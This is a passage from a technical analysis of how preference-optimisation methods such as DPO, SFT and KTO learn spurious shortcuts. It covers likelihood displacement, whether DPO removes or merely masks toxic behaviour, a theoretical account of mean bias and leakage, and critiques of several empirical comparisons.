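The cancellation of shared content also partly carries over. If two responses begin with the same words, their gradients for those words are identical and cancel exactly in DPO, as *TAB-PO* (2026) points out. After the first token that differs, even identical words follow different text, so their gradients cancel only approximately. Sasaki and Sato measured the overall effect in five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In a representative gradient vector for each model, more than 90% of the entries were near zero under DPO, compared with 4–20% under SFT. They attribute the difference to overlap between the responses and expect it to be smaller for pairs that share little text.

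This does not make DPO safer with shortcuts. If only the chosen answer has a date, the date remains after the cancellation, along with whatever makes the answer correct. The date may even make up a larger share of what is left.

What survives also affects responses outside the pair. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single DPO update raised the probability of the chosen response and of others with a similar meaning, but barely changed the probability of an independently written response. A model has to generalise like this to learn a preference from examples, but a shortcut can spread the same way, from the dated answers in the training set to dated answers elsewhere.

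In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied which features preference optimisation uses by training a small adapter that turns a model's interpretable internal features up or down. The adapter relied disproportionately on features of style and formatting, compared with features tied to concepts such as honesty. They trained the adapter instead of the model's weights, so this is only indirect evidence about DPO, but it is consistent with DPO's gradient, which reinforces any feature that separates the two responses.

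### Why chosen responses can become less probable

DPO can lower the probability of chosen responses, which researchers call *likelihood displacement*. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it. The DPO loss permits this fall, but that does not explain why it happens.

The example with dates in 90% of chosen responses shows one way DPO can make both chosen and rejected responses less probable. The average log-probability of the chosen responses is highest when the model includes dates 90% of the time, which is where SFT stops. DPO at β = 0.1 passes that point after about 130 of the steps in the earlier table and keeps going. From then on, dated responses can gain little probability, while undated ones quickly become less probable. At the DPO optimum, each dated response has gained 0.5 in log-probability since the start and each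 undated one has lost 17.4. The average change is −1.3 for chosen responses and −6.7 for rejected ones. Both averages fall because the model uses the shortcut more often than the chosen responses do.

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same rise and fall in the chosen responses' probability in a small network trained with DPO on four prompts and ten possible responses, while responses that appeared in no training pair gained probability. The paper attributes this to the loss being much more sensitive to the rejected response's probability than to the chosen one's. The two sensitivities differ by the ratio of the chosen probability to the rejected one, so if the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.001, the loss is 400 times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability.

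That ratio compares changes in raw probability, and the imbalance is less alarming when measured in log-probabilities. The gradient formula in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives the log-probabilities of the two responses equal and opposite weights, and both weights shrink as the margin grows. The imbalance therefore cannot explain the decline without some account of how the responses share parameters. Yan and colleagues provide part of that account by noting that chosen and rejected responses often share many tokens and patterns. They also say the small network exaggerates what happens in language models.

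A DPO step can lower the probabilities of both responses because they share parameters. Let a and b be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The step moves the parameters in the direction a − b, so the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to a · (a − b) and the rejected one's in proportion to b · (a − b). For a single parameter with a = 1 and b = 3, these changes are proportional to −2 and −6, so both responses become less probable while the margin between them grows. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) derives the corresponding condition for individual tokens.

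Similar responses are the most likely to have gradients that point the same way. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that displacement arises when the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses are similar. In the worst cases, probability moved to responses with the opposite meaning, and training a model to refuse unsafe requests made it less likely to refuse them. Filtering out the most similar pairs prevented this. The finding is a problem for removing shortcuts, because pairs that differ in only one feature give the clearest evidence about that feature but are also very similar.

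Some researchers have gone further and argued that DPO must lower the probability of chosen responses, but their argument does not show this. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises the argument, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is never negative. If responses come from the reference model, their average log-probability falls by this divergence when the model changes, so it cannot rise. Chosen responses are a selection from what the reference model writes, so the result does not apply to them alone. If both responses in each pair come from the reference model, the result implies only that the chosen responses cannot gain more log-probability on average than the rejected ones lose. Yan and colleagues found that the probability of chosen responses did rise at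 first.

When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it. The same work describes a *squeezing effect*, in which DPO lowers the probability of nearly every response and raises that of the one that was already most likely. If that response contains a date, squeezing could make dates more common even when the training pairs are balanced. The log-linear calculation for a single independent feature omits this effect, so its prediction that balanced pairs leave an inherited shortcut unchanged needs to be checked by counting how often real models use the shortcut in their responses.

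### Removed or bypassed?

A shortcut in the log-linear model is gone once its weight is zero, but in a network, the parts that produced a behaviour can remain while other parts keep them from affecting the output. The main evidence on whether DPO removes or bypasses such parts concerns toxic language, which is an inherited behaviour rather than a dataset shortcut.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a small model. They built 24,576 pairs of continuations in which the rejected one was toxic, which met the condition for DPO to lower an inherited behaviour. After DPO, the average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

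DPO bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text but did not remove it. The researchers had already located vectors in the model's weights that promote toxic words when the model activates them. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, and every group of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 means the same direction). Many small changes in earlier layers shifted the model's internal state so that it activated the toxic vectors less. When the researchers multiplied by ten the weights that control when seven of these vectors activate, toxicity went back up to 0.458, slightly above its original level, with no loss of fluency.

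Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether DPO works mainly by quietening toxic neurons. They used GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they gave the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity the activations they had after DPO, and left the rest of the model alone. If the explanation were right, this should have reproduced most of DPO's effect, but it reproduced 24% in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% or less in the other two.

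Most of DPO's effect on toxicity came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity after DPO, and the rest moved towards it. When the researchers copied over the activations of all the neurons that had moved away, toxicity fell further than under DPO in two models and nearly as far in the other two. This test is somewhat circular, because they chose those neurons for moving in the right direction, but it does show that the combined shifts are large enough to account for the effect.

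Yang and colleagues therefore reject the idea that DPO works mainly through a few toxic neurons, but they agree with Lee and colleagues that it barely changes the weights. They conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked". Their experiments show how toxicity falls, not how easily it returns, so the direct evidence for that conclusion is still the reversal in GPT-2 medium. The broad shifts are also compatible with Sasaki and Sato's sparse gradients, because changing a few parameters in an early layer can alter activations throughout later layers.

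Other work suggests that DPO can do more than bypass a representation, and that its effect can depend on the source of the preferences. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) measured how well probes could detect toxicity from a model's activations after DPO, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a text classifier had chosen the preferred responses, existing probes scored 0.866 and newly trained ones 0.770. When a set of ten probes had chosen them, the scores were 0.994 and 0.992. The information remained in both cases, but it was clearly harder to read when the classifier had chosen the responses.

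*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six preference methods in three model architectures. DPO often made preference-related features harder to separate, by rotating or weakening them, while KTO tended to make them easier to separate, though the effects varied with the architecture. A rotated feature remains in the model even if a probe trained before the change no longer finds it, but a weakened one may be partly gone. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) treats erasure as a separate goal and trains the model until a second network cannot distinguish toxic from harmless text using the model's internal features. Erasure would be the wrong goal for dates, where the aim is only to break the link between the date and the preference for an answer.

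None of these studies shows that bypassing is unique to DPO. Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the reference model spreads small changes across all layers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning, which lacks this penalty, may make larger changes in a few places. This is plausible, but DPO's loss has no separate penalty of that kind, and they did not compare their model with an SFT model trained on the same data. SFT can also suppress a behaviour without erasing what produces it, as Luo and colleagues found with deleted grammar rules. A fair test would train one model with each method until both used the shortcut equally often, then measure how much further training brings the shortcut back in each.

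## Does more data stop DPO from learning a shortcut?

More preference pairs of the same kind will not stop DPO from learning a shortcut that helps predict which response wins. A larger dataset removes chance patterns, such as a few dozen chosen responses that happen to be long. But if longer responses win more often than their quality explains, more data only lets DPO estimate the weight on length more precisely.

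In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (ICML 2026), Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for the log-linear model. They also make the stronger claim that, even with unlimited data, DPO will almost always give weight to a shortcut that is more common in chosen responses or correlated with core features. This claim has a large exception, because a shortcut that is strongly correlated with quality can still end up with no weight if the labels depend only on core features that the model can measure.

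### The weights DPO settles on

Let Δφ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The theory needs only two averages over the process that generates the pairs:

- μ, the average of Δφ. If chosen responses are longer on average, the entry for length is positive.
- Σ, the average of Δφ times its own transpose. Its diagonal holds the mean squared difference in each feature, and its other entries hold the mean product of the differences in two features.

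Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of every difference but leaves the products of those differences unchanged, so the labels affect μ but not Σ. A positive entry in Σ for accuracy and length means the more accurate response in a pair tends to be the longer one, whichever was chosen.

Let w be the change in the model's weights since the start of DPO, so that the margin on a pair is β w · Δφ. A step of training moves the weights in proportion to β × σ(−margin) × Δφ, averaged over the pairs. For small margins, σ(−margin) is close to 1/2 − margin/4. Substituting this gives

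average step = (β/2) μ − (β²/4) Σw

The first term pushes the weights towards whatever is more common in chosen responses. The second grows with the weights and pushes back. They balance when

Σw = (2/β) μ

Up to a constant factor, this is the formula for a least-squares regression that predicts the winner of each pair (+1 or −1) from the feature differences. The regression coefficients are Σ⁻¹μ, which equals βw/2. The weight on a shortcut therefore depends on how well it predicts the winner once the regression has accounted for the core features.

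The formula also shows when the margins are small enough for the approximation to be reasonable. Since βw equals 2Σ⁻¹μ, the margins at the optimum don't depend on β, so changing β can't make them small. They are small only if the features predict the labels poorly. Moya and colleagues put the error in the approximation to σ below 0.02 for margins up to 1, and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. In the earlier single-feature example with dates, the formula gives a margin of 1.43, while the exact value is 1.79.

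### Mean bias and leakage

Suppose the only core feature is accuracy and the only shortcut is length. We scale both so that their mean squared differences are 1, and let the correlation between the differences be 0.6. Chosen responses are more accurate by 0.1 on average, so accuracy predicts the winner only weakly and the margins stay small. Solving the two equations gives

β × weight on length = 2 × (μ_length − 0.6 × 0.1)/(1 − 0.6²)

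| Mean difference in length | β × weight on accuracy | β × weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.1625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.06 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.3125 | −0.1875 |

Moya and colleagues identify two ways a shortcut gets weight. One is *mean bias*, where the shortcut appears more often or less often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Mean bias changes the weight from the first step of training. The other is *leakage*, where the shortcut is correlated with core features. Leakage can give a shortcut weight even without mean bias, as in the last row of the table.

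The sign in that row may be surprising, because DPO learns to penalise length even though longer answers tend to be more accurate and more accurate answers tend to win. Suppose developers notice that long answers win too often and discard pairs until long and short answers win equally often. The longer answers in the remaining pairs are still more accurate on average, so they would win more than half the time if only accuracy mattered. Because they win only half the time, the shorter of two equally accurate answers tends to win, and DPO learns that pattern.

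A later paper, *Selective Tie Learning*, describes leakage as spurious features inheriting the predictive signal of core features. This describes early training well, when correlated features rise together. At the optimum, however, if the core feature favours the chosen response, as it does here, the leakage term has the opposite sign to the correlation. This matters when balancing a dataset to remove a shortcut. Balanced data left the model's use of dates unchanged when dates were unrelated to everything else, but balancing can make a model disfavour a feature that correlates with quality. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which applies the theory to factual content and writing style, also notes that cancelling the mean bias does not remove leakage. Its method relies on limiting how far training moves the model.

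### The error that more data cannot remove

To measure the harm a shortcut does when its relation to quality changes after training, Moya and colleagues compare three sets of weights: the best weights for the pairs the model meets in deployment, the weights DPO would reach with unlimited training pairs, and the weights it actually reaches with n pairs. Let J be the average of log σ(margin) on the deployment pairs, which is the DPO loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better. Then

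J(best) − J(actual) = [J(best) − J(unlimited)] + [J(unlimited) − J(actual)]

The second bracket is estimation error. The paper's upper bound on this error falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the data roughly halves the bound, apart from a small remainder due to the penalty on large weights in the paper's version of DPO. The first bracket does not contain n, so more pairs from the training distribution cannot reduce it.

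This split is true of any learning method whose training data differ from the cases it meets later. What makes it relevant to shortcuts is a further result about the size of the change. If the average core differences stay the same, the change in J from training to deployment is approximately

½ × β × shortcut weight × change in the shortcut's mean difference

In the first row of the table, length has a weight of 0.0625 (times β) and a mean difference of 0.08. If the mean difference becomes −0.08 in deployment, the formula gives a drop of 0.005. If it stays at 0.08, there is no drop, even though the model still relies on length. The model in the last row penalises length, so it would do worse if longer answers became more likely to be the better ones.

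The formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. A reversal usually also flips the correlation between length and accuracy, so the two parts of the margin partly cancel and large margins become rarer. Including the next term of the approximation reduces the drop in the example from 0.005 to about 0.002.

Error that does not shrink with more data does not prove that a model relies on a shortcut, because the best weights for deployment may use shortcuts themselves. For example, if longer answers are reliably worse in deployment for reasons the core features miss, the best weights include a penalty on length. A model that ignores length would then do worse than those weights, however much data it had.

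### The exception to the theorem

The main theorem assumes small margins and that no feature is an exact combination of the others. It states that if a shortcut has a mean bias or is correlated with core features, its weight is "generically" nonzero, which the appendix defines as nonzero outside a set of cases with measure zero. For example, with a correlation of 0.6 and a mean accuracy difference of 0.1, the weight is zero only when the mean length difference is exactly 0.06. A value picked at random from a continuous range would almost certainly not equal 0.06.

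But preference data don't come from picking μ and Σ at random. Setting the shortcut weight to zero in the two balance equations gives the general condition:

μ_shortcut = Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ μ_core

Here Σ_cc is the part of Σ for the core features, and Σ_sc is the part that links shortcuts to core features. The right-hand side is the mean shortcut difference between chosen and rejected responses that we would predict from the core features alone. The weight is zero when the actual mean difference equals this prediction.

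A very ordinary kind of data meets this condition. Suppose labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, where the chance of winning is σ of the score difference, and the scores depend only on core features, with weights v. For small score differences, the same approximation to σ, averaged over the labels, gives

μ_core = ½ Σ_cc v and μ_shortcut = ½ Σ_sc v

Substituting the first into the condition gives the second. In the example, v = 0.2 gives a mean accuracy difference of 0.1 and a mean length difference of 0.06, as shown in the middle row of the table. DPO then recovers the true weight of 0.2 on accuracy and puts no weight on length.

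The same conclusion holds without the small-margin approximation. For each pair, the expected DPO loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds that the labels favour one response over the other. If those log-odds depend only on core features, DPO can match them on every pair by changing only the core weights. If no feature is redundant, this is the only optimum.

The condition can also hold when the labels don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the small-margin formula, it's enough that the labels depend only on the core features and that the average shortcut difference is a linear function of the core differences. Centred Gaussian features have this linear relationship, whatever rule turns the core features into labels.

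This exception is close to the paper's own starting point. Moya and colleagues assume that human preferences don't change when only spurious features change, and they set the true weight on those features to zero. If the annotator also follows the Bradley-Terry model, the shortcut weight is zero. In their proof, they mention zero weight only as the result of an "exact cancellation" and don't connect it with this case. They correctly point out that their theory doesn't require Bradley-Terry labels, but the measure-zero argument gives no reason to think that such labels are rare. By the same argument, two quantities would almost never have a correlation of exactly zero, yet unrelated quantities have exactly that correlation.

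Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) make the claim more strongly in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, writing that DPO makes AIs care about every feature that correlates with true value in training, even with unlimited data and labels that never favour the worse response. This goes too far, because a feature's weight depends on whether the feature helps to predict the label once the core features are known, not simply on its correlation with true value. If true value is a weighted sum of core features and labels never favour the worse response, increasing the core weights can make the DPO loss as small as we like without using shortcuts. The optimum then lies outside the small-margin regime that the theorem assumes.

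In practice, it hardly matters whether a weight is exactly zero. A mean length difference of 0.061 would give length a nonzero but negligible weight. The theorem does not give the size of a shortcut weight, which depends on how much the shortcut adds to the core features.

### When a shortcut adds information

In the simplest case, annotators like the shortcut itself. If they prefer the longer of two equally good answers, length helps predict their choices even after accounting for every core feature. DPO learns to predict those choices, so more labels from the same people only add evidence that longer answers are preferred.

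A model can also rely on a shortcut because it measures the core features badly. Suppose the true quality difference between two responses has variance 1 and alone determines the labels. The model's measure of the difference in accuracy equals this quality difference plus noise of variance 1, while the difference in length equals it plus noise of variance 0.25. A regression weights each measurement by the inverse of its noise variance, so accuracy gets a weight of 1 and length a weight of 4. The combined score averages 5 times the quality difference. If length then reverses its relation to quality, the score averages 1 − 4 = −3 times the quality difference, and the model usually picks the worse response.

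DPO uses length in this example because length predicts quality on the training data better than any other feature available to the model, even though the annotators made no mistakes and had no preference for length. This could easily happen with language models, since a small model can count paragraphs much more reliably than it can check a proof.

A model can also learn a shortcut when it has the right features but combines them in the wrong way. For example, annotators might care a lot about whether an answer contains any errors, but very little about whether it contains two or three. A model that can only add up errors would predict some of their choices badly, and a shortcut correlated with error-free answers could partly correct those predictions.

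More comparisons of the same kinds can't separate a shortcut from a core feature if the two always vary together, although a single new kind of comparison could. Moya and colleagues' appendix on reward models gives an example with three kinds of comparison. In one kind, a core feature with a true weight of 0.1 and a shortcut with a true weight of zero always differ between the two responses by the same amount. Neither feature varies in the other two kinds, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights. If both weights start at zero, training updates them identically, and each ends up with half of the sum. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that no feature is redundant.

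When training is short, more data can reduce reliance on a shortcut if it also means more training steps. In the middle row of the table, the optimum puts no weight on length. But at the first step, the push on length is 60% as strong as the push on accuracy, since their mean differences are 0.06 and 0.1. With small steps, the weight on length (times β) climbs to about 0.047, when the weight on accuracy is about 0.121, and then falls back to zero as training continues. A developer who stopped near the peak would find a clear reliance on length that further training would have reduced.

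### The linear experiments

In tests of the theory on linear models, the results depended heavily on how the shortcut entered the data. Moya and colleagues used five core features and five shortcuts, and trained on 10,000 pairs for 15,000 steps, with 30 random seeds for each of three kinds of data. They tracked the overall size of the shortcut weights (the square root of the sum of their squares).

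One kind of data consisted of feature differences drawn directly from a Gaussian distribution with a nonzero mean, without an annotator. Margins stayed below 1, and the weights approached the predicted size. This is a good test of the formula, but the choice of distribution builds in the mean bias.

In another case, the core features and shortcuts were independent, and the simulated annotator responded to both. Margins grew well past 1, and the simple formula predicted weights that were too small. Moya and colleagues replaced 1/4, the slope of σ at zero, with the average slope at the margins the model actually reached, and the corrected prediction matched the learned weights. But this annotator did prefer the shortcuts, contrary to the assumption that changing a spurious feature leaves preferences unchanged, so the model had learned the annotator's actual preferences.

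The remaining kind of data matches the exception. Core features and shortcuts were correlated, and the annotator used a Bradley-Terry rule on the core features alone. The shortcut weights rose, then drifted down, and finished above the predicted size. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to large margins. However, with centred Gaussian features and unlimited data, both the small-margin formula and the exact DPO optimum give a shortcut weight of zero. We'd expect the weights to rise and then fall as they approach that value. The measure of their overall size cannot be negative, so random errors in the five weights always push it above zero. This run is therefore better evidence for the exception than for the theorem.

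A separate linear experiment varied the number of training pairs from 200 to 50,000 and then reversed the sign of the shortcuts at test time. With more data, accuracy on ordinary pairs rose slightly, while accuracy on reversed pairs levelled off just below chance. In a related run, the estimation error fell as 1/√n, and the total shortfall in J settled at the level set by the change in distribution. The theory predicts these results for a shortcut with nonzero weight.

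It is less clear why the shortcuts had so much weight. According to the published settings, the labels depended only on core features, and the shortcuts had a correlation of 0.75. If that was a correlation with the core features, as the paper's general description suggests, unlimited data should have removed the shortcut weights. The experiment capped the total size of the weights, which could leave some weight on the shortcuts, but not enough to push accuracy below chance if each shortcut is paired with one core feature of equal variance and all are Gaussian. The result would make sense if the shortcuts were generated from the labels and so carried information about each label that the core features lacked.

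### From 2,000 to 128,000 pairs

The most direct test of whether more data helps used a small neural network. Moya and colleagues gave each simulated response a hidden quality and used it to generate ten core features, ten correlated spurious features and one additional shortcut. A fixed random network mixed these features together, so the model being trained did not receive them as separate inputs. That model, a three-layer network, scored each response and was trained with a loss of the same form as DPO's but without a reference model, which is equivalent to training a reward model.

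With ordinary preference pairs, accuracy on the reversed test stayed near 25% from 2,000 training pairs to 128,000. This is well below chance, so the network was mostly following the shortcuts. At 50,000 pairs, the shortcut gap was about 70 percentage points. Training always lasted eight epochs with up to 1,024 pairs per batch, so the network received 16 updates on the smallest dataset and 1,000 on the largest. It had learned the shortcuts within those 16 updates, and using 64 times as much data, which also meant training for longer, made no visible difference.

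The way the features were generated largely explains this. Each core feature was the hidden quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, so even the average of all ten would miss the hidden quality by about 0.32. The additional shortcut had noise of only 0.15. The settings list its "correlation" with quality as 6, which is presumably a multiplier, since a correlation can't exceed 1. If so, the shortcut measured quality to within 0.025. A network trained only to predict quality on the training distribution would have relied almost entirely on that shortcut.

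The experiment confirms that more data does not remove a shortcut that measures quality better than the core features do. It used a nonlinear network with hidden features, a case the theorem does not cover. It did not test core features that are merely harder to learn, because the noise was in the inputs and no amount of training could have removed it. In a dataset of questions about a passage, the text usually settles which answer is correct, so a model that learned to read more carefully could measure correctness better. The theory does not rule out that more data would help in this way, because it holds the features fixed. The hotel experiment with a language model also used shortcuts that followed quality almost perfectly, and it did not vary the number of ordinary pairs.

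### Ordinary supervised learning

Theories of supervised learning lead to similar conclusions about shortcuts. According to Moya and colleagues, one line of research explains shortcuts by the order in which models learn features. Gradient descent fits easy features early, and once they have reduced the loss, little gradient remains for harder ones, which is known as *gradient starvation*. Another line studies the solution that training reaches. For example, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) derived exact solutions for linear regression that show how correlations among the inputs lead a model to rely on spurious features.

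In the log-linear model, DPO is logistic regression, a standard method of supervised classification. In both settings, whether a shortcut gets weight depends on whether it improves the prediction of the label given the other features. Moya and colleagues therefore overstate the difference for this model when they argue that the theories above do not extend to preference optimisation because pairwise comparisons produce "fundamentally different learning dynamics".

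Features shared by the chosen and rejected responses cancel out in DPO, so they cannot become shortcuts the way a background can in image classification. Also, a shortcut weight of zero in the theorem means only that DPO has not changed the reference model's reliance on the shortcut.

SFT on example responses has a similar exception. More examples usually only determine more precisely how often SFT will teach the model to include a date. But if the examples are correct answers sampled from the starting model, learning to be correct accounts for all the dates in them, so the optimum needs no extra weight on dates. If the examples come from a writer who includes dates more often than the model's own correct answers do, SFT gives dates extra weight, and more examples from that writer won't remove it.

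## What did the direct comparison of SFT, DPO and KTO find?

In the main direct comparison, SFT was usually more accurate on questions about documents, and DPO was more accurate on arithmetic. DPO's accuracy hardly changed on either task when the share of flawed training data rose from 10% to 90%. DPO may resist shortcuts, or it may have changed the model too little for it to learn them, since DPO had far less training than SFT.

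### Two kinds of flaw

Shuieh and colleagues trained three Llama 3 models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on nine datasets covering arithmetic reasoning, instructions with constraints, and questions about a document. Each dataset had two versions, one with a flaw in 10% of the data and one with the same flaw in 90%. They trained every model on every version separately with SFT, DPO and KTO, which produced 162 checkpoints (saved models).

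One kind of flaw, *feature ambiguity*, puts an irrelevant feature in the correct answers, like the date in the pair about Marc Marquez's debut.

In the other kind, *distributional narrowness*, the correct answers come from an artificially small set. In one of the document datasets, the chosen response in the flawed items is "no answer". A model can fit these items by searching the document and finding no answer, or by saying "no answer" whatever the document contains.

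Ordinary accuracy is much better at detecting a model that always says "no answer" than one that has come to favour dates. Always saying "no answer" gets every answerable question wrong, while favouring dates may only add a needless date to a correct answer.

### Accuracy at 10% and 90%

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models, for three of the nine datasets.

| Dataset | SFT, 10% flawed | SFT, 90% flawed | DPO, 10% flawed | DPO, 90% flawed |
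|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, restricted answers | 53.8 | 64.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Documents, "no answer" chosen | 46.5 | 10.8 | 30.9 | 28.4 |
| Documents, keyword in correct answers | 46.6 | 46.9 | 30.5 | 30.7 |

The biggest change is the 36-point fall in accuracy for SFT on the "no answer" data. This is roughly what we'd expect if SFT taught the models how often to say "no answer" but not when. Accuracy would fall from 46.5% to about 5% if every test question had an answer, the models said "no answer" to 10% of them after training on one version and 90% after the other, and they got the same share of the rest right each time. Accuracy actually fell to 10.8%, so the models' responses probably still depended somewhat on the question.

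On arithmetic, SFT scored 10.5 points higher with the more flawed data. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO can be relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, but DPO's advantage on this dataset is higher accuracy rather than a smaller drop, since SFT's accuracy didn't fall. With one run per condition, it is hard to say whether the restricted answers helped SFT or some of the gain was chance.

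On the documents, too, the method with the higher score has not always improved. SFT leads DPO by about 16 points in three of the four comparisons, which fits the paper's conclusion that SFT is stronger on complex tasks that depend on context. In the fourth, with 90% "no answer" data, DPO leads by almost 18 points because its score drops by only 2.5 points while SFT's collapses.

It is unsurprising that KTO and DPO gave similar results on arithmetic. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes KTO's loss as having one term for desirable responses and another for undesirable ones, each with its own weight. If the weights are equal and each pair supplies one response of each kind, KTO's first steps in the log-linear model go in the same direction as DPO's, towards features that are more common in the desirable responses. Both methods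 therefore push the model towards a date that appears only in desirable responses.

The instruction-following tasks add little evidence about robustness. When accuracy is already near zero, a shortcut can barely lower it, so a stable score doesn't show that the model is robust.

### Robustness or too little training?

Shuieh and colleagues explain their results by arguing that the best method depends on the kind of task and the kind of spurious correlation. In their view, preference-based methods suit mathematical reasoning, and SFT suits tasks where the model has to use a lot of context.

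The training settings suggest a simpler explanation, which is that SFT trained the model more than DPO did. SFT ran for three epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and DPO ran for one epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁶. The learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs is 20 times as large for SFT. This is a crude measure of how far a model moves, since it ignores the size of the gradients and the batches, but the difference is large. In the log-linear example with dates, DPO had added less of the shortcut than SFT after 100 steps and more after 1,000, so we can't tell from a comparison at such unequal points which method is more prone to shortcuts.

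DPO's scores on the documents look like those of models that stayed near their starting point. They range only from 28.4% to 30.9% across two flaws at two levels each. If "no answer" was rare among the rejected responses, a long DPO run should have pushed the models towards it even harder than SFT did. Sasaki and Sato found that shared tokens largely cancel in DPO's gradient, which is another reason to expect small changes, at least when the two answers in a pair share much of their wording.

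The paper doesn't report the same models' accuracy before this training to compare with these results. Published scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, are a rough substitute if the arithmetic tasks were about as hard. NVIDIA's *Model Information* lists 77.7% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 84.5% for the 8-billion one, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 95.1% for the 70-billion one. DPO's 78–79% is somewhat below the 86% average of these scores, and SFT's 54–64% is far below it.

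So DPO may have led on arithmetic mainly because SFT made the models worse at it, on both clean and flawed data. SFT could do this by replacing the models' usual way of working through a problem with the style of the training answers. However, the comparison is rough. In *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, a Hugging Face discussion of the 8-billion-parameter model, users compare scores of 84.5% and 76.95% on what should be the same test and attribute the gap largely to the format of the prompt. That gap is as large as DPO's apparent loss but much smaller than SFT's.

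If the same explanation holds for the documents, SFT's lead there is a real gain from training, but the models could have become better at finding answers in a passage or only better at giving answers in the form that the test accepts.

The study lacks an untuned baseline, a reversed test, a direct measure of shortcut use and repeated seeds. These gaps matter most for the keyword data, where neither method's accuracy changed by more than 0.3 points. A model that ignores the keyword would produce that result, but so would one that strongly favours it if the test never puts the keyword in a wrong answer.

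Two findings still hold. SFT on data dominated by one response badly damaged the models' answers to other questions. The fall averaged 36 points across three models, which an unlucky seed is unlikely to explain. With these settings, DPO's accuracy also depended much less than SFT's on how narrow the training answers were. The results do not show that DPO would stay this stable with more training, or that either method taught a preference for correct answers over keywords.

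### A reversed test of both methods

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) came closer to measuring shortcut use. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on 8,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset about everyday knowledge. In each training prompt, the correct option had the label "(Reward: 5)" and the others had "(Reward: 0)". SFT trained the model to give the correct letter. DPO used the correct letter as the chosen response and a random wrong letter as the rejected one.

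They then ran a reversed test, which moved the high reward to a wrong option and changed nothing else. This shortcut is in the prompt rather than the response, but the log-linear model still applies if we treat "has the high reward" as a feature of each letter. In every training pair, the chosen letter is correct and has the high reward, while the rejected letter has neither feature. The training data therefore can't determine how to divide the weight between the two features, but the reversed test shows which one received more.

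The DPO models started to reason before answering, and the test's eight-token limit cut them off, so their answers were hard to score. Jia and Wu instead compared the scores each model gave the option letters as its next token. The percentages in the table are averages over three seeds, and the leads in score come from one seed. The last column adds the two leads to show how much the label changed the score difference between the two options.

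| Training | Marked wrong option ranked first | Correct option's lead, no label | Marked wrong option's lead, with label | Effect of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99.0% | 14.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 80.9% | 14.9 | 24.2 | 39.1 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 61.9% | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | not measurable | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both methods taught the shortcut. DPO appears less susceptible judging by the percentages, especially at β = 0.1, but at that setting it had also taught the model much less about giving the correct letter, as far as these scores can show. Without a label, the correct option's lead was only 2.0, and the model still ranked option A first on about three quarters of the questions.

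Dividing the effect of the label by the correct option's lead gives a rough measure of how much the label mattered relative to correctness. The ratio is 2.3 for SFT, 2.6 for DPO at β = 0.05 and 2.7 for DPO at β = 0.1. These are single-seed averages, so small differences between them mean little, but they give no sign that the label mattered less relative to correctness under DPO than under SFT.

The DPO result at β = 0.05 is harder to attribute to weak training. The correct option's lead was about the same as under SFT and the label's average effect was larger, yet the model followed the label less often in all three seeds (77% to 87% of questions, against 98% to 100% under SFT). The label's effect must therefore have varied more from question to question. This may be a real difference between the methods, but SFT's learning rate was also ten times DPO's, which could have contributed.

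A larger β made DPO follow the label less, as we'd expect if it keeps the model closer to the reference. But at β = 0.5, the score no longer measured whether the model followed the label. The model ranked A first on all 300 questions, with or without a label, so it would have seemed to follow the label on the 17.3% of questions where A was the marked wrong option. According to logs from two of the three runs, the model had still learned to rank its training pairs correctly. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that training had no effect, which is also a reason for some caution about DPO's flat scores in the study by Shuieh and colleagues.

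Jia and Wu don't have accuracy figures for DPO's completed answers. A model that reasons before it answers might correct its first inclination or justify it. Their comparison shows that DPO can teach a shortcut as well as SFT can. It doesn't show how well either method teaches the preference for correct answers when the models trained with each have learned the shortcut equally well.

### How much flawed data does it take?

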